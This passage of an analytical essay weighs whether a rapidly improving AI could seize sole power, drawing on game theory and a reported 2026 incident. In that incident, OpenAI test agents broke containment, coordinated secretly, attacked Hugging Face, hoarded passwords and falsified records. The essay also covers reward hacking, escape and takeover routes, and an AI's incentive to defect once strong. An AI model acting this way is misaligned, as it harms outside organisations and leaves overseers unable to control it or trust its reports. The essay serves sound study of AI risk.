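Kokotajlo was less worried about theft. He reasoned that spies would not work much faster in a faster world, because they would still be people. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. But the Soviets had to produce their own plutonium, whereas a thief with a model's weights already has the finished product, so a single theft could erase a lead of several years.

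Theft would not always restore the balance, though. The thief needs enough chips to run the model, and one participant in the discussion under Grace's summary pointed out that the leader's code might suit only the leader's computers. If a thief took the weights at the start of a four-week takeoff and couldn't improve them as fast as the leader, the stolen copy would be badly out of date by the end. Theft also creates a rival only if the copied AI serves its new owner and doesn't cooperate with the original.

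### What would control take?

A large lead in AI research does not by itself give an AI power over people. Today's models are far from the general competence a takeover would require. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organization's standard for an employee. Even a much better AI would need several kinds of resources to take over.

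Money is probably the easiest resource to get. An AI could trade on financial markets or sell its work, then use the income to rent chips and hire people. But its property would be safe only as long as governments chose to protect it. One participant in the discussion under Grace's summary imagined a hedge fund that secretly used AI to dominate the markets. Other traders would notice its returns, and investigators would soon look into it. Christiano thought it much more likely that governments would seize a dominant company's assets than that the company would get away with seizing everyone else's.

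An AI could also take over computers. *Paths to singleton* describes a loop in which an AI breaks into poorly defended machines, uses them to improve itself and then breaks into better defended ones. Some of the necessary skill already exists. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, working backward from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

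Defenders could cut off stolen machines, or design them to become useless when captured, so the attacker would have to seize enough at once to survive the response. Defenders also need time. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that at the start of December the US government and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption that can resist quantum computers. Replacing encryption across the internet takes years, so an AI that discovered a serious weakness during a takeoff could use it long before everyone was protected.

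An AI could persuade people who have access it lacks to help it. This is often compared to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires. A few hundred Spaniards defeated millions of people, but disease and large numbers of local allies helped them. Kokotajlo, commenting under Grace's summary, thought the allies made the comparison better. An AI might advise one side in a human war and end up in charge when the war ended. It would not need a robot army, but taking power this way would take as long as the war.

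The weapons Amadori and colleagues list include new biological weapons, cyberattacks that prevent an enemy from retaliating, and huge coordinated swarms of drones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research on earlier general-purpose technologies that gives reason to doubt that AI would quickly bring military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Drones would have to be manufactured, while biological weapons and cyberattacks need much less industry, so they are more plausible in a sudden takeover. But a pandemic that killed the people who run power stations would soon leave the AI without electricity.

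An AI could rule through people, as human dictators do, without replacing them. To outlive those people, it would need machines that could run mines, power stations and chip factories and build more machines. If it started with 1,000 capable robots and needed a million, the number would have to double ten times. That would take ten years if it doubled every year, or ten months if it doubled every month. At Hanson's fastest projection for a future economy, a doubling every week, it would still take ten weeks, which is longer than the whole takeoff in the FOOM scenario.

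### Do experiments limit what intelligence can achieve?

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) argues that a superintelligence would still have to wait for things to happen in the physical world. He represents an agent's effect on the world as IKC + KC + C, where I is intelligence, K is knowledge and C is control, meaning the actions the agent is able and permitted to take. Every term contains C, so an agent that can't act has no effect, however intelligent it is. The formula is schematic, and Luuk does not measure its terms in real systems.

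He then simulates agents that look for useful ideas by testing them one at a time. With probability β, an agent picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the ideas are useful, its chance of picking a useful one is

β + (1 − β) × r

A more intelligent agent has a higher β, but its tests take just as long. A superintelligent agent with a β of 0.9 finds useful ideas 1.7 times as fast as an ordinary agent with a β of 0.1 if half of all ideas are useful, and 8.3 times as fast if only one in a hundred is. It can never be more than nine times as fast (0.9 / 0.1).

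Superintelligence has a large advantage only when useful ideas are rare, and even a large advantage doesn't mean quick results. This is a problem for anyone who expects a fast takeoff through new physical technology. In one pair of simulations, adding useless ideas raised the superintelligent agent's advantage from 1.8 times to 7.5 times because the ordinary agent slowed down. The superintelligent agent took about 12 steps in one case and 13 in the other. When each test took 100 times as long, even a perfect agent needed about 95 times as long to finish. If an AI has to invent nanotechnology to take over, it must also finish the necessary experiments during the takeoff.

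Waiting for approvals also reduces an AI's advantage. When Luuk added mandatory delays to a simulation of purely digital work, the superintelligent agent's advantage fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The agent wastes so little time on bad ideas that waiting makes up much of its total. It still finishes first, so these delays give people more time but don't make the AI weaker.

The ninefold limit depends on the numbers Luuk chose. If ordinary researchers have a β of 0.001, the limit is 900-fold. A real superintelligence might also run thousands of tests at once or design one experiment that settles many questions. Luuk acknowledges that his model leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone. Still, reasoning doesn't remove every delay. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012.

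The best reply is that a takeover may not need any physical discovery. Existing knowledge and weapons might be enough, and an AI can test an attack on software as fast as computers can run it. Luuk accepts that purely digital work is an exception. He recommends that critical systems require physical keys or approval from several people, so that hacking one account or deceiving one employee is not enough, but he recognizes that companies have commercial reasons to remove such barriers. A sudden takeover is therefore possible where defenses are weak, though building an industry that can run without people would still take just as long.

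### Would nuclear weapons stop it?

A country that can still launch nuclear missiles after a surprise attack can destroy its enemy's cities, along with the power stations and data centers an AI needs. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The free world must prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, nevertheless predicts that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. Amadori and colleagues note that he expects this to hold even against nuclear deterrents. In one of his examples, robot factories produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. That would require enormous industrial growth first, so an AI could not do it within weeks.

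Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe faster ways to undermine deterrence. AI could help locate missiles and submarines, and autonomous weapons could attack the systems that commanders use to order a launch. But the attacker would have to destroy almost everything. If an enemy has ten missile submarines and the attacker has an independent 90 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all ten is 35 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all ten, the attacker would need about a 99 percent chance against each.

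An AI might accept risks that a government would not. One participant in the discussion under Grace's summary doubted that the United States would have gambled on an even chance of world dominance or destruction, but thought an AI with an enormous future to gain might. However, an AI that still depended on human industry would have a lot to lose and could wait.

Rivals might attack the leading AI project before it gains decisive power. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares superintelligence to a nuclear monopoly, which gives a country that expects to come second a strong incentive to act before it loses. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that states in this position would consider sabotage and even missile strikes on data centers. Such attacks could stop the leader if takeoff lasts a year, but if it lasts four weeks, rivals might not learn of it in time. They might also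 attack a project that was never going to win.

### When would a lead become sole power?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether AI at any level of ability could dominate everything below that level. An AI at level 30 might easily overpower a world at level 15 but not a rival at level 29. To gain decisive power, the leader therefore needs a large gap and has to use it before rivals have AI good enough to defend them. A higher speed-up widens the gap but doesn't lengthen the head start, so a project three months ahead will face rivals with their own automated research three months later. The project can gain more time only by holding its rivals back.

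The following estimates combine how large the gap is with how long it takes to turn a lead into control. They are judgments, since nobody has seen such a contest.

| Head start | Speed-up | Time needed to gain control | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 2 times | Weeks or years | No singleton, because rivals are only six months of progress behind |
| Three months | 10 times | Weeks | Possible if computer and military defenses are weak |
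| Three months | 10 times | Years | Unlikely, because rivals have strong AI long before the leader finishes |
| Three months | 100 times | Weeks | Likely, unless someone steals the AI or nuclear deterrence holds |
| Three months | 100 times | Years | Depends on whether the leader can hold its rivals back |
| Two years | 10 times | One year | Likely, even without a sudden takeoff |

Public evidence puts today's companies in the top row, and the closest of them are much less than three months apart. A sudden takeoff would change that quickly and probably leave one project far ahead. But the AI could gain sole power within weeks only if it won with computers, weapons and people that already exist, and neutralized several nuclear powers at once.

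More plausibly, an AI would use its lead to keep rivals from catching up, and then spend a year or more building its own industry with people's help. During that time it would depend on those people, who could refuse to cooperate if they understood what it was doing.

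## Could it happen by accident, and would it be a single AI?

People may not understand what an AI is doing if its takeover is an accident, as the FOOM scenario assumes. "Accident" can mean three different things:

- Unexpected capability: the developers did not expect the AI to become so capable so soon.
- Unintended goal: training left the AI with a goal that its developers did not choose.
- Unauthorized action: the AI does something that nobody gave it permission to do.

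Each can happen without the others. GPT-3's abilities surprised people in 2020, but it only produced text when someone asked for it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an AI in a boat-racing game that learned to keep collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Its makers had not intended that goal, but the program could do nothing outside the game. An AI could also have the goal its makers chose and still take a forbidden shortcut, such as deleting a colleague's files to free up space.

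A sudden takeover is fully accidental only if the developers don't expect the AI's jump in capability, the AI has a goal they didn't intend, and it acts without their approval. If they expect the jump and go ahead anyway, they are knowingly gambling. If the AI has the goal they intended, they get the future they were aiming for, whether or not anyone else wants it. If they approve its actions, people are seizing power with an AI's help.

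One part of this scenario makes the others more likely, so it would be a mistake to estimate the chance of each part separately and multiply the results. For example, a flawed goal may do no harm until a jump in ability gives the AI untested options, and the goal can then lead to actions that nobody authorized.

A completely unexpected jump is less plausible than it was in 2008, because the leading companies are now watching for one, as Pachocki's warning about 2027 shows. Developers could still be wrong about the timing or which abilities arrive first.

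### How can training produce a goal nobody chose?

In current systems, unintended goals are most likely to come from reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behavior more common. The scores often come from a program or another model, which may miss cheating that its designers did not foresee.

Suppose a model can honestly solve 60 out of 100 programming tasks. Another version solves the same 60 and tricks the grader on 10 more, so it scores 70 and training favors it. On the 60 tasks both solve, you can't tell from the scores whether a model is aiming for good programs or for high marks. The two goals lead to different results only where the grader is wrong, and in those cases training rewards aiming for high marks.

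OpenAI found a case like this in its own training. An agent asked to recreate a piece of software found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. In its chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem, the agent had questioned whether this was allowed before going ahead. OpenAI also found that complex cheating became more common during one of its training runs, and that training had reinforced it.

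A model that learns to cheat may also start misbehaving in other ways. International Business Times UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic experiment from November 2025, in which a model learned to cheat on real programming tasks. It then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do any of this.

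These tendencies fall well short of the fixed, far-reaching goal in the FOOM scenario. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos Preview model had no dangerous coherent goals, but had sometimes been willing to take misaligned actions to complete a task. A model that seeks a high score on its current task has no obvious reason to take over the world. It may still have a reason to acquire other people's computers and passwords, because getting them is an instrumental goal for almost any task.

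### What happened at Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had relaxed its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. Many got around both restrictions.

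Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

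Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could have completed as instructed. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up. They soon worked out the hidden data without using the required flaw, but they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the grader would check how they got the answer. Hundreds then attacked Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

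The agents divided up the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted often passed part of the job on to others. Some agents recruited others that had nearly used up their computing budgets, and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but help the rest of the group. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long time.

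The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A few refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to get access to data by emailing a real person under false pretenses, or at least through a hijacked system.

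None of the agents tried to warn people. The investigators found only three to six that considered it. Some of these wrote that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. Some agents raised concerns on the message board instead, where only other agents were likely to read them.

The details are less certain than the main events. The transcripts were very long, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, even though copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts.

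### Did the agents rebel?

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, quotes two experts who disagreed about whether to call the AI's behavior "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, thought the word was wrong because the AI had cheated to do what OpenAI asked. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, thought it was fair because the behavior went far beyond what OpenAI intended, though he did not mean that the model had developed malicious goals of its own.

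Both men spoke before the investigators had read the transcripts. Fortune (2026) also reported in July that the AI had not known it was hacking, and quoted a Hugging Face employee saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts contradict the claim that the AI didn't know, since many agents wrote that they had no permission for what they were doing. But they do support the view that the agents were taking an assigned task too far. The agents mostly tried to deceive the grader and automated security checks, and seldom wrote about deceiving people.

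This is only partly reassuring. In Yudkowsky's example of the molecular smiley faces, the AI doesn't rebel either. It pursues a goal that its makers specified badly, and people are in the way.

OpenAI found that some agents also drifted from their tasks and began to collect access and passwords because these might be useful to the group. The investigators had an AI classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack at its height. It classified 97 as wanting information about the grader or access to it, and 66 as having a broader interest in shared computers or passwords. The investigators did not check these classifications closely, but the results suggest that a narrow goal can lead to a fairly general search for power over computers.

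| Kind of accident | July 2026 | What FOOM requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected capability | Agents working together got further than OpenAI had prepared for | A jump to vastly superhuman ability within weeks |
| Unintended goal | Agents sought a passing score by forbidden means | A lasting goal that gives the AI a reason to take and keep power |
| Unauthorized action | About 700 agents attacked another company | Actions that overcome every government and rival |

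OpenAI had less excuse for being surprised than the table suggests. An agent left the first unauthorized note for other agents on May 12, during training, and an internal team noticed similar activity later that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. Its security staff uncovered the full activity only after an alert on July 19, 68 days after the first note, which is enough time for two four-week takeoffs.

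Better safeguards would have helped a lot. OpenAI calculated that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure in this test when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. An AI far more capable than its monitors might get past such safeguards, but these agents ran without them.

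The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can act without authorization on a large scale, but it involved no recursive self-improvement. Although the agents built better tools and found better ways to work together, OpenAI was testing the model at the time, so their work did not change its weights.

The agents did not gain lasting control either. Many of the runs ended early on July 12, probably because something outside the group stopped them, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. Agents then gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and OpenAI began shutting down the test runs on July 19. To keep control, the agents would have needed computers that OpenAI could not switch off.

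One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. That could be right if later models are better at avoiding detection. But there have been more incidents since, and so far people have stopped them.

### Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's pause

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes smaller cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have and getting around restrictions to reach data that required payment or special access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the known cases had minimal impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal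 evaluations.

An AI can also act without authorization because it is wrong about its situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained access to other organizations' systems during tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had given it access to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The harm did not require an unintended goal, because attacks that were acceptable in a simulation were harmful on real systems.

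OpenAI had another containment failure within about two months of discovering the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause OpenAI had announced in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, was narrower and affected only some reinforcement learning.

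The September pause is evidence that companies can stop and are sometimes willing to. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted it would lose ground to competitors by stopping. However, a pause works only if people notice the problem while they still control the computers. Noticing was easy enough with a model that had gained limited internet access, but it would be much harder with one that had spent two weeks improving itself in secret.

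### Are thousands of copies one agent or many?

Whether the many copies of a leading company's AI count as one agent depends on how closely their goals and actions fit together.

Copies of a model share the same weights and training, so they tend to react to a situation in similar ways. At least two of the July agents independently thought of setting up personal mailboxes on the message board. Some agents also had exactly the same task. When the agent that founded the board met a copy with the same task and a much larger computing budget, it gave the copy its notes, and the copy became the main organizer.

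But each copy sees different instructions and history, and may have a role, such as recruiter or coordinator, that gives it different priorities. In July, agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to wait. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. They also developed rules for reserving shared equipment and vetoing plans, though they didn't always follow them.

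AIs with identical weights can still have different goals, because some goals refer to whoever holds them. If every copy aims to fill the galaxy with smiley faces, they all share one goal. But if each copy aims to pass its own test, the copies may help one another when one copy's pass doesn't hurt the others' chances, and they would become rivals if only one could pass. In ExploitGym, the agents had little reason to compete, since a general way to fool the grader would have helped all of them.

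The agents' sacrifices fit this picture fairly well. Those that risked their own tasks usually had little computing budget left or believed they had already spoiled their chances. One promised to take part in a risky experiment, tried to put it off for two hours and gave in when another agent pressed it to keep its word. Another set up an experiment but removed it minutes before submitting its answer, because it might have made the agent fail. A single agent would not have to bargain with itself like this. Still, many agents shared discoveries that didn't benefit them, and wrote that they wanted to help their peers.

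OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication grew out of training that taught models to work in teams, so being copies may not be the main reason they cooperated. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also joined in, although they had different weights from most of the group. Models from one company, or perhaps from several, might therefore cooperate against people's wishes without being identical. Anthropic has also described cases where a model acted against a user's instructions to protect another model.

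A well-coordinated group of agents can affect outsiders in much the same way as a lone optimizer. Hugging Face faced a single attack, even though many agents were involved. The group could try many approaches at once, keep what worked, and continue when individual members stopped. One agent's doubts did not necessarily slow the group down. When an agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and went ahead.

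Copies are also less likely than people to give one another away. Suppose 700 people join a conspiracy and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is less than one in a thousand. Copies of one model are not independent, so if training makes one copy unlikely to report the others, the same is probably true of all of them. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in.

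But the group was more fragile than a single optimizer would be. Activity fell sharply after the main coordinators of the attack stopped running on July 12. A group of copies could also stay united long enough to seize power and then disagree about what to do with it. If they worked apart for months, their different experiences could make their aims diverge, and each improved version of the model would have different weights from the last. The July agents worked together for only a few days and had a grader to beat, so they are a poor guide to how copies would behave with no opponent left.

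## Why does repeated interaction produce restraint, and what changes for a lone power?

An agent that has opponents or needs partners can have good reasons to behave well even if it cares about no one. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another, explains how those reasons arise and when they stop applying.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the standard model, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are the usual ones:

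| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 3, they get 3 | You get 0, they get 5 |
| You defect | You get 5, they get 0 | You get 1, they get 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gets you more either way, so two players who care only about their own payoffs end up with 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

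Cooperation can still fail when two sides take turns. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume imagined two farmers whose crops ripen at different times. Each needs the other's help with the harvest, but whoever gets help first then has no reason to return it. Both foresee this, so neither helps and both lose their crops. People who build a powerful AI are in the position of the farmer who helps first.

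Repetition changes the calculation. Let w be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. It can stand for impatience or for the chance that there will be a next round at all. Suppose both players cooperate until one defects, and then defect forever. A player who always cooperates gets

3 + 3w + 3w² + ... = 3 / (1 − w)

A player who defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

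5 + w + w² + ... = 5 + w / (1 − w)

Cooperating yields at least as much as cheating when w is at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. Cheating gains 2 today and loses 2 in every later round, so it yields more only if the future counts for little.

Restraint depends on whether there will be another round, and fast AIs could fit a great many rounds into a short takeoff. A known last round is more of a problem than a lack of time. Neither player has anything to lose by defecting in the last round, so both will. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. An AI that could foresee when it would no longer need anyone would know which round was its last.

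This argument requires each player to be certain that the other is rational and reasons in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a slight doubt can make it rational to cooperate often, and people playing long games of known length mostly behave as if there were no fixed end until the last few rounds. An AI might therefore behave well until shortly before it became strong enough to do without people.

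### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that would play the repeated game against one another. Tit for tat won the first tournament, which had 14 entries. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 63 entries, which tit for tat also won.

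Axelrod thought tit for tat succeeded because it never defected first, answered defection at once, returned to cooperation as soon as the other player did, and was easy to understand. It can never finish a match ahead of the other player, since it defects only after the other has done so. It won overall by scoring well with many different partners.

The second tournament was less decisive than its fame suggests. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the original programs and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63 percent of the reruns, and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31 percent. Tit for tat is hard to beat when the original entries make up most of the field, but several lesser-known programs do well against more varied opponents. In a similar tournament held for the twentieth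 anniversary of Axelrod's book, tit for tat came fourteenth out of fifty.

Tit-for-tat also handles mistakes badly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they can take turns punishing each other for a long time. With occasional random errors, their average payoff in a long game falls from 3 to 2.25, no better than if both chose at random. Programs that forgive some defections avoid this when errors are rare.

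Knight and colleagues still confirmed Axelrod's broader finding that successful programs tend to cooperate, respond to defection and forgive. But the announced rules of the second tournament favored cooperation. Each match had only about a 0.35 percent chance of ending after any given move, so w was above 0.99. Losing a round also never removed a program from the match or reduced its power to punish.

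### Stable rules can be bad rules

Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. If both players always defect, neither gains by cooperating, so permanent defection is also an equilibrium. More generally, by the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, then for any percentage there is an equilibrium in which they both cooperate in that percentage of rounds.

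Some equilibria are also very unfair. Suppose a weak player cooperates in every round, while a strong one cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones. If either breaks the pattern, both defect forever. The strong player averages 4 a round and the weak one 1.5. With a w of 0.9, neither can gain by breaking the pattern, because each would get only 1 a round afterwards.

An AI could therefore deal with people for years and still settle into rules that leave them barely better off than open conflict would. This weakens the hope that a slower takeoff would produce good norms by itself. Given time, the parties may reach an equilibrium, but which one they reach depends partly on their expectations and bargaining power.

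### Opponents who don't come back

Restraint in a repeated game also depends on a cheated player being able to retaliate. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), describes two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Tit for tat is useless to them, because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other is killed and can't retaliate. Repetition doesn't make cooperation possible in a situation like this, however long their future together might be.

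A world where either side can win by surprise is dangerous even if neither side is growing stronger. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a situation in which people either trust an AI or try to preempt it, and the AI either cooperates or fights. Under some payoffs there are two equilibria, one in which both attack and one in which neither does. If the AI expects an attack, it has more reason to fight, which can give people more reason to preempt it.

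Fearon doubts that this kind of mutual fear often causes war by itself. If both sides prefer peace as long as the other keeps it, they should be able to reach it by talking. He also notes that Europe's leaders had lived in peace with the same weapons before the crisis of July 1914. A fast-changing AI would be a harder case, since nobody would have lived with its abilities.

### What happens when power shifts?

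An example shows how a change in power can end a peace that both sides were happy to keep. Suppose each round of peace is worth 3 to people and to an AI alike, with a w of 0.9. Lasting peace is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30 to each. Each side loses 40 in a war, and the winner takes a prize worth 100. If one side surrenders, it gets 0 and the other takes the prize without a fight.

| | The AI's chance of winning is 40% | The AI's chance of winning is 90% |
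|---|---|---|
| Lasting peace is worth, to each side | 30 | 30 |
| War is worth, to the AI | 40 − 40 = 0 | 90 − 40 = 50 |
| War is worth, to people | 60 − 40 = 20 | 10 − 40 = −30 |

At 40 percent, both sides prefer peace, but at 90 percent the AI attacks, even though its goals are the same in both columns. It probably gets the whole 100, because people would rather surrender than fight, but even a war would be worth more to it than peace.

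Now suppose people know that the AI's chance will rise from 40 to 90 percent. They can fight now, while war is still worth 20 to them, or enjoy the peace until the AI is ready and then get nothing. If the shift comes after two rounds, waiting is worth 3 + 2.7 = 5.7. A longer delay makes waiting much more attractive:

| Rounds of peace before the shift | Value of waiting, to people | Better choice for people |
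|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 | Strike now (20) |
| 5 | 12.3 | Strike now (20) |
| 11 | 20.6 | Wait |
| 20 | 26.4 | Wait |

A slow shift therefore removes people's reason to strike first and gives them more good years before any attack. The AI still has a reason to attack at the end, because it faces the same choice after twenty rounds as after two.

The numbers are illustrative. At present, people would lose far less than 40 by switching off any AI, and no AI has close to a 40 percent chance of winning a war. People would also have to see the shift coming in order to strike first, and in the full FOOM scenario they don't. The danger of a first strike by people therefore arises mainly in a takeoff that is fast but visible.

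### Why a promise is not enough

Both sides in the example would gain if the AI could bind itself to keep the peace. In the two-round case, people would get 30 instead of 20, and the AI would get 30 instead of the 0 it can expect when people strike. But once the AI is strong, it gains by breaking its promise, and people know this in advance. This is a commitment problem, in which a party that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later.

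Fearon used this idea to explain preventive wars, in which a declining state attacks a rising one. The two states may agree completely about how strong each is and what each wants. In his model, the rising state need not plan an invasion. Once it is stronger, it can demand more and the declining state will have to accept, so the declining state fights now because it fears the terms of a later peace. German leaders in 1914, for example, worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia could have promised to hold back, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, though he doesn't think it was the only cause.

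The rising side can try to make concessions in advance. In the example, each round of peace is worth 6 in total, so the AI could give people all of it until the shift. Over two rounds that comes to 6 + 5.4 = 11.4, which is less than the 20 they can get by fighting. Four rounds would be enough. If the shift is very fast, there is too little time for even the largest concessions to match what people could get by fighting.

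In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) states as a general condition that war becomes unavoidable when the shift in power within one round of bargaining is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. For example, if fighting would destroy a fifth of everything at stake, patient states go to war over a rise of more than 25 percentage points in one side's chance of winning. A 50-point rise could therefore cause a war if it came all at once, but need not if it came in five steps of ten points each. If fighting would destroy half of everything at stake, no rise is large enough to cause a war.

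For AI, the length of a round depends on how quickly the parties can make and revise agreements. Governments often take months or years to negotiate anything important. A four-week takeoff would fit inside a single round, whereas a ten-year takeoff might leave time for dozens of adjustments. This difference is probably the best argument that speed matters for peace between people and AI.

Concessions can shift power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded small islands from Finland. The Finns refused partly because they thought Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. An AI that asked for more chips or control of a power station would raise the same worry. Powell shows that concessions need not lead to war if each changes the balance of power only slightly. A concession that changes it a great deal at once, such as computers that people can't switch off,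 is more dangerous.

### Could a rising AI make itself trustworthy?

A rising power can sometimes limit its own strength. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why states don't always do this, given that they sometimes create demilitarized zones and abandon weapons programs. If the AI in the example accepted limits that kept its chance of winning at 55 percent, war would be worth only 15 to it, and people would rather fight for 5 than surrender for 0. Peace at 30 would be the best choice for both.

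People would have to be able to check such a limit, which is harder with software than with tanks. The AI also needs a reason to accept it. It has one when the shift is only two rounds away, because the limit saves it from being attacked. But if the shift is twenty rounds away, people won't strike anyway, and an AI that waits and then takes over can expect about 38.5 in total, more than the 30 it would get by accepting the limit. So a slow rise makes early conflict less likely, but it also removes the AI's selfish reason to accept limits. People would have to insist on them while they could still enforce them.

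Partial trust can be enough to prevent a first strike. With two rounds to go, people in the example do better by waiting if they think there is at least a 59 percent chance that the AI will never use its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about countries. It considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage from AI against them. If they are nearly certain that it would, convincing them looks very difficult, though perhaps still possible with major political effort and technical breakthroughs. If they are unsure, which the paper treats as more realistic, even imperfect reassurance might keep them from starting a preventive war.

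Such reassurance makes people less likely to attack, but it doesn't change how likely the AI is to attack. If the 59 percent figure is wrong, people have given up their last good chance to act.

### Does justice need equals?

Long before game theory, Hume similarly argued in *Of Justice* (1751) that rules of justice, especially those about property, exist because they are useful. People wouldn't need property if everything were as plentiful as air, and they wouldn't respect it if they were starving after a shipwreck. The rules are useful in between, when goods are scarce enough to fight over and people are only moderately generous.

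Hume then imagined rational creatures so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we would owe them "gentle usage" out of humanity but not, strictly speaking, justice, because justice requires a society and a society requires some degree of equality. They could have no property against our will, since "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

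People facing a vastly superhuman AI would be in the position of those creatures. Hume's distinction matters because coexistence norms, as defined earlier, leave others alive, free and in possession of their property, while humanity in his sense might only keep them alive. A compassionate AI could keep everyone healthy and comfortable, as people keep pets, and still decide where they live and what they own.

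Hume knew that humane feeling is an unreliable protection for the weak. He wrote that Europeans had imagined themselves so far above the peoples they called Indians that they threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity" in dealing with them. The Europeans' superiority was great but not total, yet believing it was total was enough to make them abandon those restraints.

Hume also described something close to a singleton. If each person could survive and reproduce alone, he argued, they would be incapable of justice and would put themselves before every other being whenever they could. But when families join into societies and societies begin to trade, the rules of justice widen to include everyone who takes part.

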